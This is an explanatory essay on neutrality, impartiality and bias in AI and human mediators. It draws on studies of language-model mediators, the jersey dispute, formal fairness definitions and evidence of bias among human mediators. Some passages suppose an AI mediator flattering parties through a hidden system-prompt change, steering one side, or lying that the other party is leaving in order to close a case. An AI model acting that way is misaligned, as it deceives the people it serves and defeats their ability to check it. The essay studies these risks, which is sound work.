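# Neutrality, bias and hidden influence of AI mediators

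## What mediators do, and which tasks language models now perform

In mediation, a third party (the mediator) talks with the people or organisations in conflict (the disputants, or parties) and helps them reach their own agreement. The mediator cannot impose terms, and either side can walk away. An AI mediator is a system that does some or all of this work using a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. It may interview each side, summarise what they want, suggest terms or write up the settlement. People expect a mediator to be impartial, which means treating the parties alike unless a relevant difference justifies treating them differently. Companies now sell AI mediators to the public, so it matters whether these systems are impartial and how anyone could tell.

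In ordinary negotiation, no third party takes part. In arbitration, a third party hears both sides and makes a binding decision. AI is now used in arbitration too. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian provider, launched a service in August 2026 in which software decides small claims and a human arbitrator checks the award before its release. The American Arbitration Association has an AI Arbitrator that drafts awards for a human to review and issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Bias is harder to spot in a mediator than in an arbitrator, because an arbitrator issues a decision that the loser can read and object to, while the parties to a mediation sign the result themselves.

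A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk by asking questions, calming tempers and making sure each has understood the other. An evaluative mediator also assesses the claims, and may tell a party that its case is weak or suggest a figure. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes how a human mediator, Myer Sankary, used ChatGPT for the evaluative part. A landlord wanted $550,000 over a broken lease, and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a number, got $275,000, and kept it secret. He then asked both sides whether they would accept the unseen figure if their talks failed, and they agreed. They resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000. Until they settled, the arrangement was closer to arbitration than to mediation, because both had promised to accept a number that neither had chosen.

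### The jersey dispute

Several experiments on AI mediators use the same invented dispute between a buyer and a seller. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) wrote it with an expert in dispute resolution for *KODIS* and had pairs of people act it out over text chat.

The buyer has a terminally ill nephew who adores the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and pays $75 for a replica of Bryant's championship jersey. The jersey that arrives has the name of a player the buyer has never heard of. The buyer asks for the right one. The seller replies that the website offered a Los Angeles Lakers jersey, with no particular player, and that all sales are final. The buyer looks again, sees that the website no longer mentions Bryant, and concludes that the seller has changed it and is lying. The buyer posts a bad review to warn others.

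The seller gives a different account. The website always stated that the jersey was not for a specific player, and the buyer demanded a refund two weeks after the sale. Another seller had complained about the same buyer, so to the seller this looks like an attempt to extort a lower price. The buyer then posted a review calling the seller "a liar and a crook", and the seller responded with a bad review of the buyer. Both have near-spotless reputations to protect.

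They have four things to settle:

- whether the buyer gets a refund, in full, in part or not at all
- whether the buyer takes down the review of the seller
- whether the seller takes down the review of the buyer
- who, if anyone, apologises.

Hale and colleagues deliberately gave the two sides conflicting facts. Nothing in the scenario establishes what the website said on the day of the sale, so a mediator who decides that one side is lying can only be judging by how that side tells its story. The dispute is also hard to settle. Somebody walked away in about 18% of the dialogues, compared with 3.5% in an earlier collection in which pairs of people negotiated a deal. Hale and colleagues attribute such differences to disputants being stuck with each other and angry about something that has already happened, whereas people making a deal look ahead and can find another partner.

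### Where influence can enter

Mediators have no power to decide a dispute, but they do a lot before the parties sign an agreement. Adri, an AI mediator from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, is a useful example because LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) and Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* both describe its procedure. It costs $299 a case. Its founder, the lawyer Renee Jackson, recommends it for two-party disputes under $25,000, which would include the jersey dispute, although the fee is four times the jersey's price.

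The process starts with intake, a private chat in which each party answers questions about what happened and what would put it right. Adri has a list of required questions and fits the wording to the case. The wording affects what the dispute becomes about, since a buyer asked to describe the nephew's disappointment rather than the website will produce a case about hurt rather than a product listing.

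Adri then generates a summary of each chat. The party can correct it before the other side sees it, but this safeguard only catches errors that the party notices. These steps also shape the list of issues. If the jersey dispute is framed as a question about a refund, a seller who mostly wants the bad review removed has nothing to gain from talking.

Adri then departs from common practice by generating a settlement proposal immediately, before either party has made an offer. Jackson's reason is that people waste hours manoeuvring over who goes first. The parties vote on the proposal and see each other's votes, and each can explain its own vote in confidence. Up to 15 proposals can follow over seven days. Human mediators hold similar private talks, called caucuses. A mediator who has heard both sides in private knows roughly where each will give way and can write the next proposal accordingly.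 Neither party can check how the mediator used what the other disclosed.

Adri doesn't fit neatly into either of the two styles of mediation. According to Mediation Magazine, it doesn't analyze the law or estimate how a claim would fare. Mediation providers have asked for a score that estimates this, but Jackson is wary of building one, partly because language models tend to be very optimistic about anyone's case. Yet Adri suggests terms from the first round, which a strictly facilitative mediator would avoid.

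Adri can also do two tasks that look clerical. It can tone down an angry message before it goes to the other side, but if "you lied to me" becomes "the listing was unclear", the edit removes the accusation as well as the anger. It can also draft the settlement agreement. The American Arbitration Association (2026) sells a tool that drafts the agreement to mediate, which comes at the start of the process.

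### How a language model produces a mediator's words

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the text so far. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a draft proposal has reached the words "The seller could offer a", and the model gives "partial" a probability of 60% and "full" a probability of 25% (the figures are invented). If the program continued from that point a hundred times, about sixty drafts would propose a partial refund and about twenty-five a full one. The rest of each draft would then build on the word drawn.

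This is why the same input can give different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, although tiny differences in the arithmetic can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. The buyer and seller see only one output, but a researcher who wants to know how a model treats buyers in general has to run the dispute many times.

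The probabilities come from training. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, first adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In a second stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. In the standard method, the developer trains another model to predict those marks and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. This makes the model polite and useful. But the marks record what a rater liked, and the rater usually stands in for one person asking for help, whereas a mediator serves two people who want opposite things.

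The last element is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer (the organisation that configures the system and offers it to disputants) places before the conversation. Disputants usually can't see it. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) instructed a model mediating the jersey dispute to step in at personal attacks, deadlock or "unreasonable demands", so what counted as unreasonable depended on the model. Adri has instructions to disregard demographic information and work only from the case file. Such an instruction makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model processes the system prompt and the parties' messages as one long text.

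In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) show that rewriting a prompt can change how often a model affirms the person it talks to. Their system, built on GPT-4o, talks privately with one party before a mediation, works out what that party wants and writes a report for the human mediator. Human mediators often skip this preparation. In a survey that the paper cites, 34% of mediators held no substantive talks beforehand in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases. Students preparing for an invented quarrel between roommates talked either to the system or to a professional mediator. Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the system's messages and 18.9% of the professionals' messages. When Bergen and Kraus instructed the model to validate less, challenge vague answers and ask how the roommate might see things, its rate fell to 16.8%. A deployer who wanted to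 flatter customers could presumably raise the rate just as easily, and no party would see the change.

### Models at work as mediators

Automated dispute resolution is older than language models. By 2014, eBay was handling over 90% of its 60 million yearly disputes without human involvement, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Embracing the Inevitable*. Language models can also handle free text, which lets them take on disputes that don't fit a form. The current version of Dyspute.ai's Adri went on sale in January 2026. Early testers wanted a human involved, and the company now sells mainly to mediation providers, whose staff can watch a case on a dashboard and step in. Stanford's CodeX TechIndex, a directory of legal technology, lists *EasySettle.ai* as another active service, for disputes like those in small-claims court. But AI mostly assists trained mediators rather than replacing them, as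 the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School notes.

Researchers have gone further than commercial products. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model choose when to intervene in recorded disputes over a jersey. People who compared its messages with those of novice human mediators generally judged the model's more effective. Other teams have built systems for groups instead of pairs. The Habermas Machine, for example, drafts statements that people who disagree about politics might all endorse.

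Online quarrels are a harder setting, since nobody there has asked for a mediator. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 hostile Reddit threads and gave twelve models two tasks. In "judgment", the model identifies unfair claims and the points where the conflict escalated. In "steering", it writes a message to calm the thread. For each thread, three large models proposed criteria for good mediation, human annotators edited the list, and another model scored the results out of ten. All twelve models averaged between 7.81 and 8.41, though they ranged from a very small open model to some of the strongest commercial ones of the time. Such a narrow spread suggests that the scoring barely distinguished good mediation from mediocre.

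Li and colleagues also had a model simulate how the quarrelling users would reply. The simulated users became less toxic but hardly less argumentative. No real user saw any of the messages. Li and colleagues then compared the models' mediations with ones written by people, and they credit the models with neutrality. But the comparison relied on counts of things like toxic words, questions and uses of "you", and a message can do well on all of those while still taking one side's account of the facts as true.

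### An early favourable result

The same difficulty affects a better-known study, *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote 50 short disputes, each with two messages from Party A and two from Party B. For every dispute, a team member and GPT-4o each chose one to three interventions from a Canadian government list of thirteen, which includes encouraging the exchange of information, meeting each party privately and proposing solutions. Each then wrote a message to the parties. GPT-4o based its message on the human's choice of interventions so that the two messages were comparable. An evaluator compared the messages without knowing which one GPT-4o had written.

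Evaluators rated the model's choice of interventions as good as the human's or better in 62% of the disputes, and its message in 84%. They also rated qualities such as empathy and "neutrality and impartiality" separately, and on each the model matched or beat the human in at least 80% of cases.

None of the people who wrote or rated the messages had training in mediation or was a native English speaker. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that fluent prose may have helped the model. They also noticed that the human writers lost marks for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. In one dispute, A wants B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refuses and makes fun of A. The human writer told B to delete it, saying that keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both found funny. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's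 message, which sounds more neutral. But if the human was right about the law, A's legal claim is a relevant difference between the parties, and a mediator can take account of it without being partial.

So the evaluators were judging how a message reads. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the model treats parties alike. That would have required giving it the same dispute with the roles exchanged, so that B complains about A in the same words, and checking whether its suggestions also switched sides. Each dispute also ended with the mediator's message, so the study has no settlements to compare. If a model had politely nudged the accused party to give way in all 50 disputes, the evaluators would have had no way to notice, because each looked at one message at a time.

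## Neutrality, impartiality and independence as distinct standards

Tan and colleagues had evaluators score "neutrality and impartiality" as a single quality, but these are different standards, and people often confuse both with independence. A mediator is neutral if it has no preference of its own about the outcome. It is impartial if it treats the parties alike, except where they differ in relevant ways. It is independent if it has no tie to a party that could reward or punish it.

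Suppose a court pays a mediator a bonus for every settlement, whatever the terms, and she presses the buyer and the seller in the jersey dispute equally hard. She is impartial and independent, but she isn't neutral, because she wants a deal even if one of them would be better off without it. If the seller pays her whole fee, but she treats both sides alike and has no preference about how the case ends, she is neutral and impartial but not independent.

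Each standard can also hold without the other two. A mediator who is employed by the seller and badly wants a settlement is still impartial if he treats both sides alike, though he is neither independent nor neutral. A stranger to both parties who backs the buyer because he loves Kobe Bryant is only independent. A mediator who is employed by the seller and doesn't care about the result, but skims the buyer's messages because they are long, is only neutral.

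In the United States, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution require mediators to be impartial, which they define as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator who can't be impartial must withdraw. The standards also warn against prejudice based on a party's background, beliefs or "performance at a mediation". Their rules on independence are less strict. A mediator with a conflict of interest must disclose it but can usually continue if everyone agrees. One party may also pay more of the fee than the other, as long as this doesn't affect how the mediator behaves.

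The code has no separate standard of neutrality, but two of its rules serve a similar purpose. Mediators must not undermine the parties' free choice to raise settlement rates, and they should not accept a fee that depends on the result. The code has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it. A joint committee of the drafting organisations is now reassessing it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Mediation Standards of Conduct*.

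People who call a mediator fair may also mean one of three other things:

- **Even-handed process:** both parties get the same chance to speak, see the evidence and respond to proposals.
- **Balanced outcome:** both parties gain or give up about the same amount.
- **Equal concern:** the mediator works for both parties and tries to help each of them. Mediators sometimes call this multipartiality.

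The US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service expects mediators to show equal concern as well as impartiality. Under its *Standards of Practice for Shared Neutrals*, a mediator "must be committed to aid all parties". A mediator who ignored both sides equally would be impartial but would fail this requirement.

### Impartiality as swap invariance

Impartiality has a formal version that suits software. Call the file of a dispute d and the mediator's output M(d). Let S be the operation that exchanges the two parties' names and their places in the file, such as whose statement comes first, while the facts stay with the roles of buyer and seller. The mediator is swap invariant if

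M(S(d)) = S(M(d)).

If the mediator proposes that Bob refund Alice $40 when Alice bought the jersey from Bob, it should propose that Alice refund Bob $40 when Bob is the buyer. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the condition has to apply to probabilities. For every possible output y, the chance of getting y from the original file should equal the chance of getting S(y) from the swapped file. If 60% of the drafts in the original case offer Alice a partial refund, 60% of the drafts in the swapped case should offer Bob one.

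A system can satisfy this condition and still be badly skewed. Suppose it never proposes a refund. Alice gets nothing when she is the buyer and Bob gets nothing when he is, so the system satisfies the condition even though it favours every seller over every buyer. On a shopping platform, where the same companies are always the sellers, it therefore favours those companies. A system that pressures everyone into settling also satisfies the condition.

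The definition also depends on first deciding which features belong to the name and which belong to the facts. The buyer's near-spotless reputation might be relevant to whether the buyer is telling the truth, in which case it is one of the facts and should stay with the role of buyer when the names are swapped. The buyer's accent should make no difference, so it should move with the name. The equation doesn't determine which features are relevant, and disputants may disagree about that.

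### Maximum equal approval

Another way to define neutrality is to ask the people on each side. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) looks for a standard for chatbots that discuss politics. He first rejects the idea that a neutral system changes nobody's mind. A model trained to have no effect on opinions would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone. The objection applies to mediation too, since a mediator who never changed anyone's mind would settle few disputes.

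Stray instead proposed "maximum equal approval", where people approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the same percentage of approval on both sides, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray, Yang and colleagues made this precise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). They discard any answer if another would please one side more and the other no less. From the rest, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

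Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, converting ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 from people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from people on the conservative side. When the researchers told the model to write one paragraph for each side, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. This balanced answer was the best of eight on 60% of the issues.

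A rule that picks the refund with equal approval on both sides rewards people for refusing to compromise. Suppose 100 buyers and 100 sellers vote on how much of the $75 to refund. Buyers' approval rises steadily from nobody at $0 to everybody at $75, and sellers' approval falls in the same way. Approval is then equal at $37.50, where half of each side approves. If 40 of the sellers instead reject any refund, approval is equal at about $28, with roughly 37% on each side, which saves the sellers more than $9.

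With one buyer and one seller, the rule can break down completely. If the seller approves only of paying the buyer nothing, and the buyer approves only of getting something, no proposal pleases both. Paying nothing and paying everything are then equally lopsided, so the rule can't choose between them. Stray and colleagues guarantee a single best answer only by assuming that approval can shift smoothly from one side to the other.

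The rule works better for a mediator's summaries than for its settlement terms, because Stray's original question was whether an answer fairly includes a person's view. A seller who rejects every refund might still agree that a summary describes their case fairly. But some people object even to a fair summary of both sides. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they saw the balanced answer instead of one arguing their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disliking any mention of the opposing view.

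### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Some scholars of mediation think that no mediator can be neutral. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A neutral mediator would bring no values or preferences of its own to the dispute.
2. Nobody can mediate without choosing what to ask, what to repeat and which problem to discuss first.
3. These choices affect the outcome.
4. The choices depend on the mediator's ideas about what matters and what is fair.
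5. So every mediator's values affect the outcome, and no mediator is neutral.

Cobb and Rifkin (1991) studied how mediators described their work and how they talked in sessions. They found that mediators' talk of neutrality rested on ideas about justice, power and ideology, and concluded that neutrality is better understood as something mediators do through language. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) trace the values in AI systems to training data, algorithms and the way people use the systems.

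Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny, and Adri's required questions and early proposals are choices of the kind they describe. But the conclusion concerns neutrality, and a mediator may be impartial even if it is true. For example, a mediator who believes that apologies matter will bring up an apology in every case, which affects outcomes without favouring Alice over Bob. Premise 4 is also open to objection, because some choices follow from the parties' own requests or from an agreed procedure.

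Fisher and colleagues themselves reply that developers can approximate neutrality, because it can be a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, draws on a study of community mediation to argue that treating neutrality as an aspiration distracts people from asking whether the standard itself works against fair results. I think her warning is a good reason to ask which influences remain, but a mediator who keeps interrupting one party is still less neutral than one who doesn't.

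A related argument is that neutrality contradicts itself. Rifkin, Millen and Cobb took it to consist of impartiality, which means not siding with anyone, and "equidistance", which means supporting each party in turn. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, disputes that equidistance belongs in the definition, and removing it would remove the contradiction. Even if equidistance is included, helping Alice explain her case and then helping Bob explain his seems compatible with treating them alike.

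Gibson, Thompson and Bazerman (1996), in *Shortcomings of neutrality in mediation*, would replace neutrality with instructions that a mediator can follow. The mediator should push for agreement only if there are terms that both parties would prefer to walking away, look for terms that capture all possible gains, and help the parties think about fairness. The first instruction would rule out a mediator who wants a settlement whatever its terms.

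### The case for a biased mediator

Scholars of international relations have argued that a neutral mediator, even if possible, might be less useful than a biased one. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, begins with a mediator who tells one side to lower its demands because the other side will fight, and asks why anyone should believe her.

In Kydd's model, two sides divide something worth 1. The first demands a share, and the second accepts or goes to war. The first side doesn't know how much war would harm the second, so a larger demand carries a larger risk of war. The mediator has imperfect information about this harm. An unbiased mediator in the model doesn't care who gets what and only wants to avoid war.

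Suppose the mediator learns that the second side is probably weak. If we work through the model with the values in Kydd's illustrations (and a war cost of 0.3 for the first side, which his thresholds imply), an honest report leads the first side to demand 0.50, with a 20% risk of war. If she falsely reports that the second side is tough, the demand falls to about 0.42 and the risk to 3%. She would therefore say "they'll fight" whatever she had learned, and the first side can work this out, so it ignores her.

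A side can believe a mediator who shares its interests when she advises restraint, because she would regret seeing it ask for too little. Her bias must be limited, though, because a mediator who cares more about those interests than the side itself does would encourage it to make reckless demands.

Kydd's main example is Kosovo in 1999. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic that NATO might invade, and Milosevic could believe him because Russia was sympathetic to Serbia. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They didn't believe Haig, whose sympathies were with Britain. The comparison suggests that a warning is more credible when the mediator sympathizes with the side being warned, but NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, which probably made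 the Russian warning easier to believe.

The mediator who fails in Kydd's model is indifferent between settlements but strongly prefers a settlement to none, which gives her a reason to lie. She is therefore not neutral in the full sense. Kydd notes that someone with no interest in what the listener does can be believed, like a stranger asked for the time. The model is thus a stronger argument against mediators who strongly want a settlement than against neutral ones.

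Kydd's later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, also limits the case for bias. It finds that when a mediator must convince two sides that they can trust each other, a mediator biased toward one side is ineffective, as is one who only wants cooperation. A mediator with moderate views of its own can succeed, and a reputation worth protecting can make up for limited bias.

Evidence from real wars is mixed. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, argues that neutral mediators hurry the parties into lower-quality agreements, while biased mediators ensure that the terms protect their own side. A critique in E-International Relations faults such research for judging mediation almost entirely by the peace deals it produces. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, finds advantages in having several mediators whose biases cover both sides, which supports balance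 rather than a single biased mediator. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, report that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially if it acts even-handedly. A mediator that does so is impartial but not independent, in the terms used above.

### Two hard cases

Two variations on the jersey dispute show where the definitions differ. In the first, an archived copy of the website proves that the listing promised a Kobe Bryant jersey, but the seller still denies it. In the second, both sides agree on the facts, and the law clearly entitles the buyer to a full refund.

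| Standard | The seller denies a proven fact | The law gives the buyer everything |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Allows the mediator to correct the seller or stay silent | Allows any proposal that doesn't come from the mediator's own preference |
| Impartiality | Allows the mediator to challenge only the seller, because the evidence is a relevant difference | Allows a one-sided proposal, because the entitlement is a relevant difference |
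| Independence | Gives no guidance | Gives no guidance |
| Even-handed process | Both parties see the archived page and can respond | Both parties can learn and discuss the law |
| Balanced outcome | Favours a partial refund, which rewards the denial | Favours a partial refund, which costs the buyer money owed |
| Equal concern | The mediator explains to the seller why the denial will fail | The mediator helps the seller limit the damage without hiding the buyer's right |
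| Swap invariance | Passes a system that always corrects falsehoods, or one that never does | Passes a system that always follows the law, or one that always splits the difference |
| Maximum equal approval | May favour leaving out the page, because the seller dislikes it | Depends on whether the buyer knows the law |

The balanced-outcome standard does worst because, if a mediator always moves toward the middle, a party with a weak case gains by inventing a stronger one. Impartiality does better because it allows for relevant differences, but somebody must still decide whether the evidence is good enough. FMCS also tells mediators not to favour any "position taken by a party". Read literally, that could stop a mediator from endorsing the buyer's account even after the archived page turns up. The Model Standards tell mediators to promote honesty and never knowingly misrepresent a material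 fact, so a mediator following them could not present the denial as true.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, and they designed their study around questions of value. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they leave this for future research. That expectation may not hold in the second case, where a buyer who has never heard of the legal right might approve of half a refund, and so might the seller. Their equal approval would then depend on the buyer's ignorance.

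The first instruction from Gibson, Thompson and Bazerman is useful here. A buyer who can easily collect $75 in court has little reason to accept $40. Unless the seller offers something else, such as removing the bad review, there may be no terms that both sides prefer to walking away. If there are none, the mediator should stop pushing for a settlement.

### Applying the standards to software

An AI mediator has no career to protect and no friends among the parties, but it has a developer, a deployer and tendencies that come from training. Independence therefore has to apply mainly to the developer and deployer. A seller, for example, could gain influence by bringing the deployer thousands of cases a year. The disclosure rules for human mediators carry over easily. A deployer can tell the parties who pays, whether one of them is a regular customer and which developer's model it uses, which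 matters if the developer is a party to the dispute.

The definition of neutrality needs rewording for language models, since it is unclear whether they have preferences in the ordinary sense. The parties need to know whether a model's outputs tend toward particular results, such as a half refund or a settlement of any kind. Training can cause such a tendency, and so can a system prompt that instructs the model to close as many cases as possible. Equal concern also has to be defined by how much useful help each party gets, because nobody can check whether the model cares.

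Of the three standards, impartiality needs the least change to apply to AI, because it already concerns how the mediator treats people. Swap invariance is easier to test in software than in a human, who would remember the first hearing when the same dispute was repeated with the parties swapped. The duty to withdraw is harder to transfer because a model may not detect its own partiality, so the deployer has to decide when to take it off a case.

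Kydd's problem also applies to AI mediators. If a company advertises its settlement rate, a party has reason to doubt its AI mediator's warning that the other side is about to walk away. A reputation for honesty could help, since the same model may handle thousands of disputes and one exposed lie would damage its credibility in all of them. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues make a similar argument about democratic governments in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*. These governments risk more by deceiving parties as mediators because their media are more likely to expose it. But private mediation is confidential, and if a mediator tells each party that the other is about to leave, they are unlikely to discover the deception unless they compare what they were told.

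## How partial human mediators and arbitrators have been found to be

An AI mediator that sometimes favours one side might still be fairer than the person who would otherwise handle the dispute. Judging this requires knowing how partial human mediators are, and the evidence is limited. Much of it comes from one small claims court, a set of tape recordings and experiments on judges.

### Small claims in Albuquerque

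Legal scholars have long suspected that mediation is riskier than court for people with little social power, because mediators work in private with few rules. Working in public under formal rules might restrain judges' prejudices. Neil Vidmar, however, argued from his studies of small claims in the 1980s that the choice between court and mediation made little difference once he allowed for how much the defendant had admitted owing.

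LaFree and Rack (1996), in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, compared judges' decisions with mediated settlements in claims of up to $5,000 in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They analysed 312 cases that judges decided and 154 that the parties settled for money in mediation. For each case, they divided the amount the claimant (the person suing) obtained by the amount requested. They then compared this ratio between "Anglos", meaning non-Hispanic whites, and minority claimants, most of whom were Hispanic. The 129 volunteer mediators worked in pairs and were trained not to give opinions on settlements or likely court outcomes.

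LaFree and Rack found that in mediation, Anglo men obtained 71% of their claims on average and minority men 40%. In court, the figures were 74% and 55%. Much of the difference came from the kinds of cases people brought. Anglo men were more likely to bring collection cases, in which a business typically pursues an unpaid debt, and claimants in these cases tended to recover more. After adjusting for such differences, LaFree and Rack found no significant ethnic or gender gap in court, but in mediation minority men still obtained about 20 percentage points less than Anglo men. Minority women obtained about 15 points less, but chance could plausibly explain that gap. Anglo women did about as well as Anglo men when they sued, and may have done slightly better when they were sued.

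The mediators' ethnicity also mattered. The table shows the average share of the claim obtained, before any adjustment, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Mediators | Anglo claimants | Minority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anglos | 71.5% (46) | 37.4% (18) |
| One Anglo, one minority | 75.9% (32) | 40.6% (14) |
| Two minority | 60.7% (27) | 49.5% (16) |

With two minority mediators, the gap between Anglo and minority claimants was smaller and not statistically significant, partly because Anglo claimants obtained less. But only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, and a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a 95% range for the gap from 34 points in favour of Anglos to 12 points in favour of minority claimants, so we can't conclude that it disappeared. In LaFree and Rack's adjusted analysis, however, minority claimants' disadvantage was significantly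 smaller with two minority mediators than with two Anglos.

The mediators may not have caused all of the gap. LaFree and Rack found that the people being sued, especially Anglos, conceded less to minority claimants during mediation. Minority claimants also settled for something other than money about twice as often as other claimants (26% of cases against 12.5%), and they were more satisfied when they did. One Hispanic jeweller, who had sued an Anglo businessman over a damaged silver belt buckle, accepted a settlement without money. She said she wasn't happy with it but was "very satisfied" with the outcome.

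Other cases look more like partiality. In one, a Hispanic man who had witnesses sued his Anglo neighbours for vandalism after they had confessed to most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and concentrated on helping the neighbours work out what they wanted. Overall, minority claimants dropped their claims nearly three times as often as Anglo claimants. LaFree and Rack think Anglo mediators tended to treat an Anglo's demand for money as fixed and a minority claimant's as negotiable.

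The comparison with court has its own problems. Two of the three judges belonged to minorities, and those two heard more than half of the cases. The judges also knew that the study concerned ethnicity and gender, which the researchers hadn't told the mediators. Either fact, rather than the formality of a courtroom, could explain the absence of a gap in court.

### Selective facilitation

In *Selective Facilitation*, Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989) used recordings of divorce mediation in Britain to study how a mediator influences the parties, which settlement figures can't show. They had 45 sessions from 15 cases, handled by three mediators, and analysed about 13 minutes of one session almost line by line.

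Paul and Hazel have two children under five. They have agreed on custody, visits and support payments, but not on the family home. Hazel wants to stay there with the children. Paul, who is living with his sister, wants to sell it and buy a place of his own. It then emerges that the couple own a second house, in Britvale, which they rent out. Paul wants to sell both.

The mediator asks Paul whether he could live in Britvale, when she could have asked about his plan. When he says it has tenants, she asks whether he could get them to leave, and then whether he is sure he couldn't. He concedes that a court might evict them if he needed the house as a home. But he still wants to sell it, so the mediator suggests that he and Hazel take one house each. Paul objects that the family home is worth much more. The mediator then mentions that Hazel's father paid off the mortgage, which might entitle Hazel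 to a larger share, although Hazel says she wouldn't expect one.

Paul complains that emptying the Britvale house could take up to a year. The mediator responds by listing what the couple have already agreed, then proposes that they start the support payments and leave the houses for later. Paul says he can't afford the payments while Hazel stays in the house, and adds that the arrangement affects his children. The mediator answers, "you're not proposing to take their home away", which he can hardly dispute without sounding like a bad father.

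She then asks Hazel whether she would try the plan, but doesn't ask Paul. She offers to send a written summary to both lawyers, recommends trying Britvale again and says she won't suggest another meeting. She never explores the sale of both houses.

In what Greatbatch and Dingwall call selective facilitation, the mediator creates opportunities to discuss the outcome she favours and avoids discussing the alternative. Nearly everything she says is a question, a summary or a possibility, so she could defend each remark as neutral. Her preference is visible only in the conversation as a whole. They distinguish this from ordinary chairing, such as keeping people on the topic, which needn't favour any outcome.

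They found the technique repeatedly in their recordings. Outright obstruction was less common, but in another session a mediator discouraged one party from offering terms that the other would have accepted. Their later paper, *The Marginalization of Domestic Violence in Divorce Mediation* (1999), examined how mediation sessions handle allegations of violence, a subject where steering the conversation elsewhere could do much more harm.

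The recordings are good evidence that a mediator can steer people while appearing neutral, but they come from one British service and can't establish how common this is. Greatbatch and Dingwall don't claim that Paul would have got his sale if the mediator had explored it, and they don't call her conduct unethical, because it supported the children's interest in keeping their home. She had a preferred outcome, so she wasn't neutral. Whether she was partial depends on whether the children's need for a stable home was a relevant difference between the two plans.

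### Pressure to settle

A mediator may also favour settlement, whatever the terms. One woman in the Albuquerque study, whose neighbour was suing her, said the mediators "kept trying to talk me into paying". She refused, and the neighbour dropped the claim.

LaFree and Rack saw signs of such pressure in the ten cases where two women mediated a claim brought by a minority woman. Nine reached agreement in the session and the tenth immediately afterwards, compared with about 60% of mediated cases overall. In the six cases that the researchers could measure in money, the claimants obtained an average of 6% of what they had asked for, compared with 67% in other cases with two female mediators.

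LaFree and Rack suggest that female mediators worked harder to reach an agreement when one side refused to pay and the other was willing to accept something other than money. A mediator who does this may be equally warm to both parties, but the pressure falls on whoever concedes more easily. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion about female mediators, and some claimants may have got something they valued more than money.

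### Experiments on judges

Researchers can learn more from judges because they can give many judges the same written case and change one detail. These experiments are also relevant to arbitrators, who decide cases in a similar way but may have another reason to favour companies that bring them repeat business.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment. One was anchoring, the pull of a first figure on later judgments. Judges estimated damages in an invented injury case, but some first ruled on a request to dismiss it for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that type of federal lawsuit. The request had no merit, so the figure should have made no difference. But the 50 judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, nearly 30% less than the $1,249,000 average among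 the 66 who hadn't seen it, according to Buck (2008) and the legal website Above the Law.

The researchers explain in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that an anchoring figure makes a reasonable estimate look too large or too small, much as an adult looks small next to an elephant. Anchoring can favour either plaintiffs or defendants, depending on the figure, and Buck notes that this affects lawyers' incentives to file hopeless requests. All five errors had a significant effect on the judges, though the judges resisted two of them somewhat better than laypeople did.

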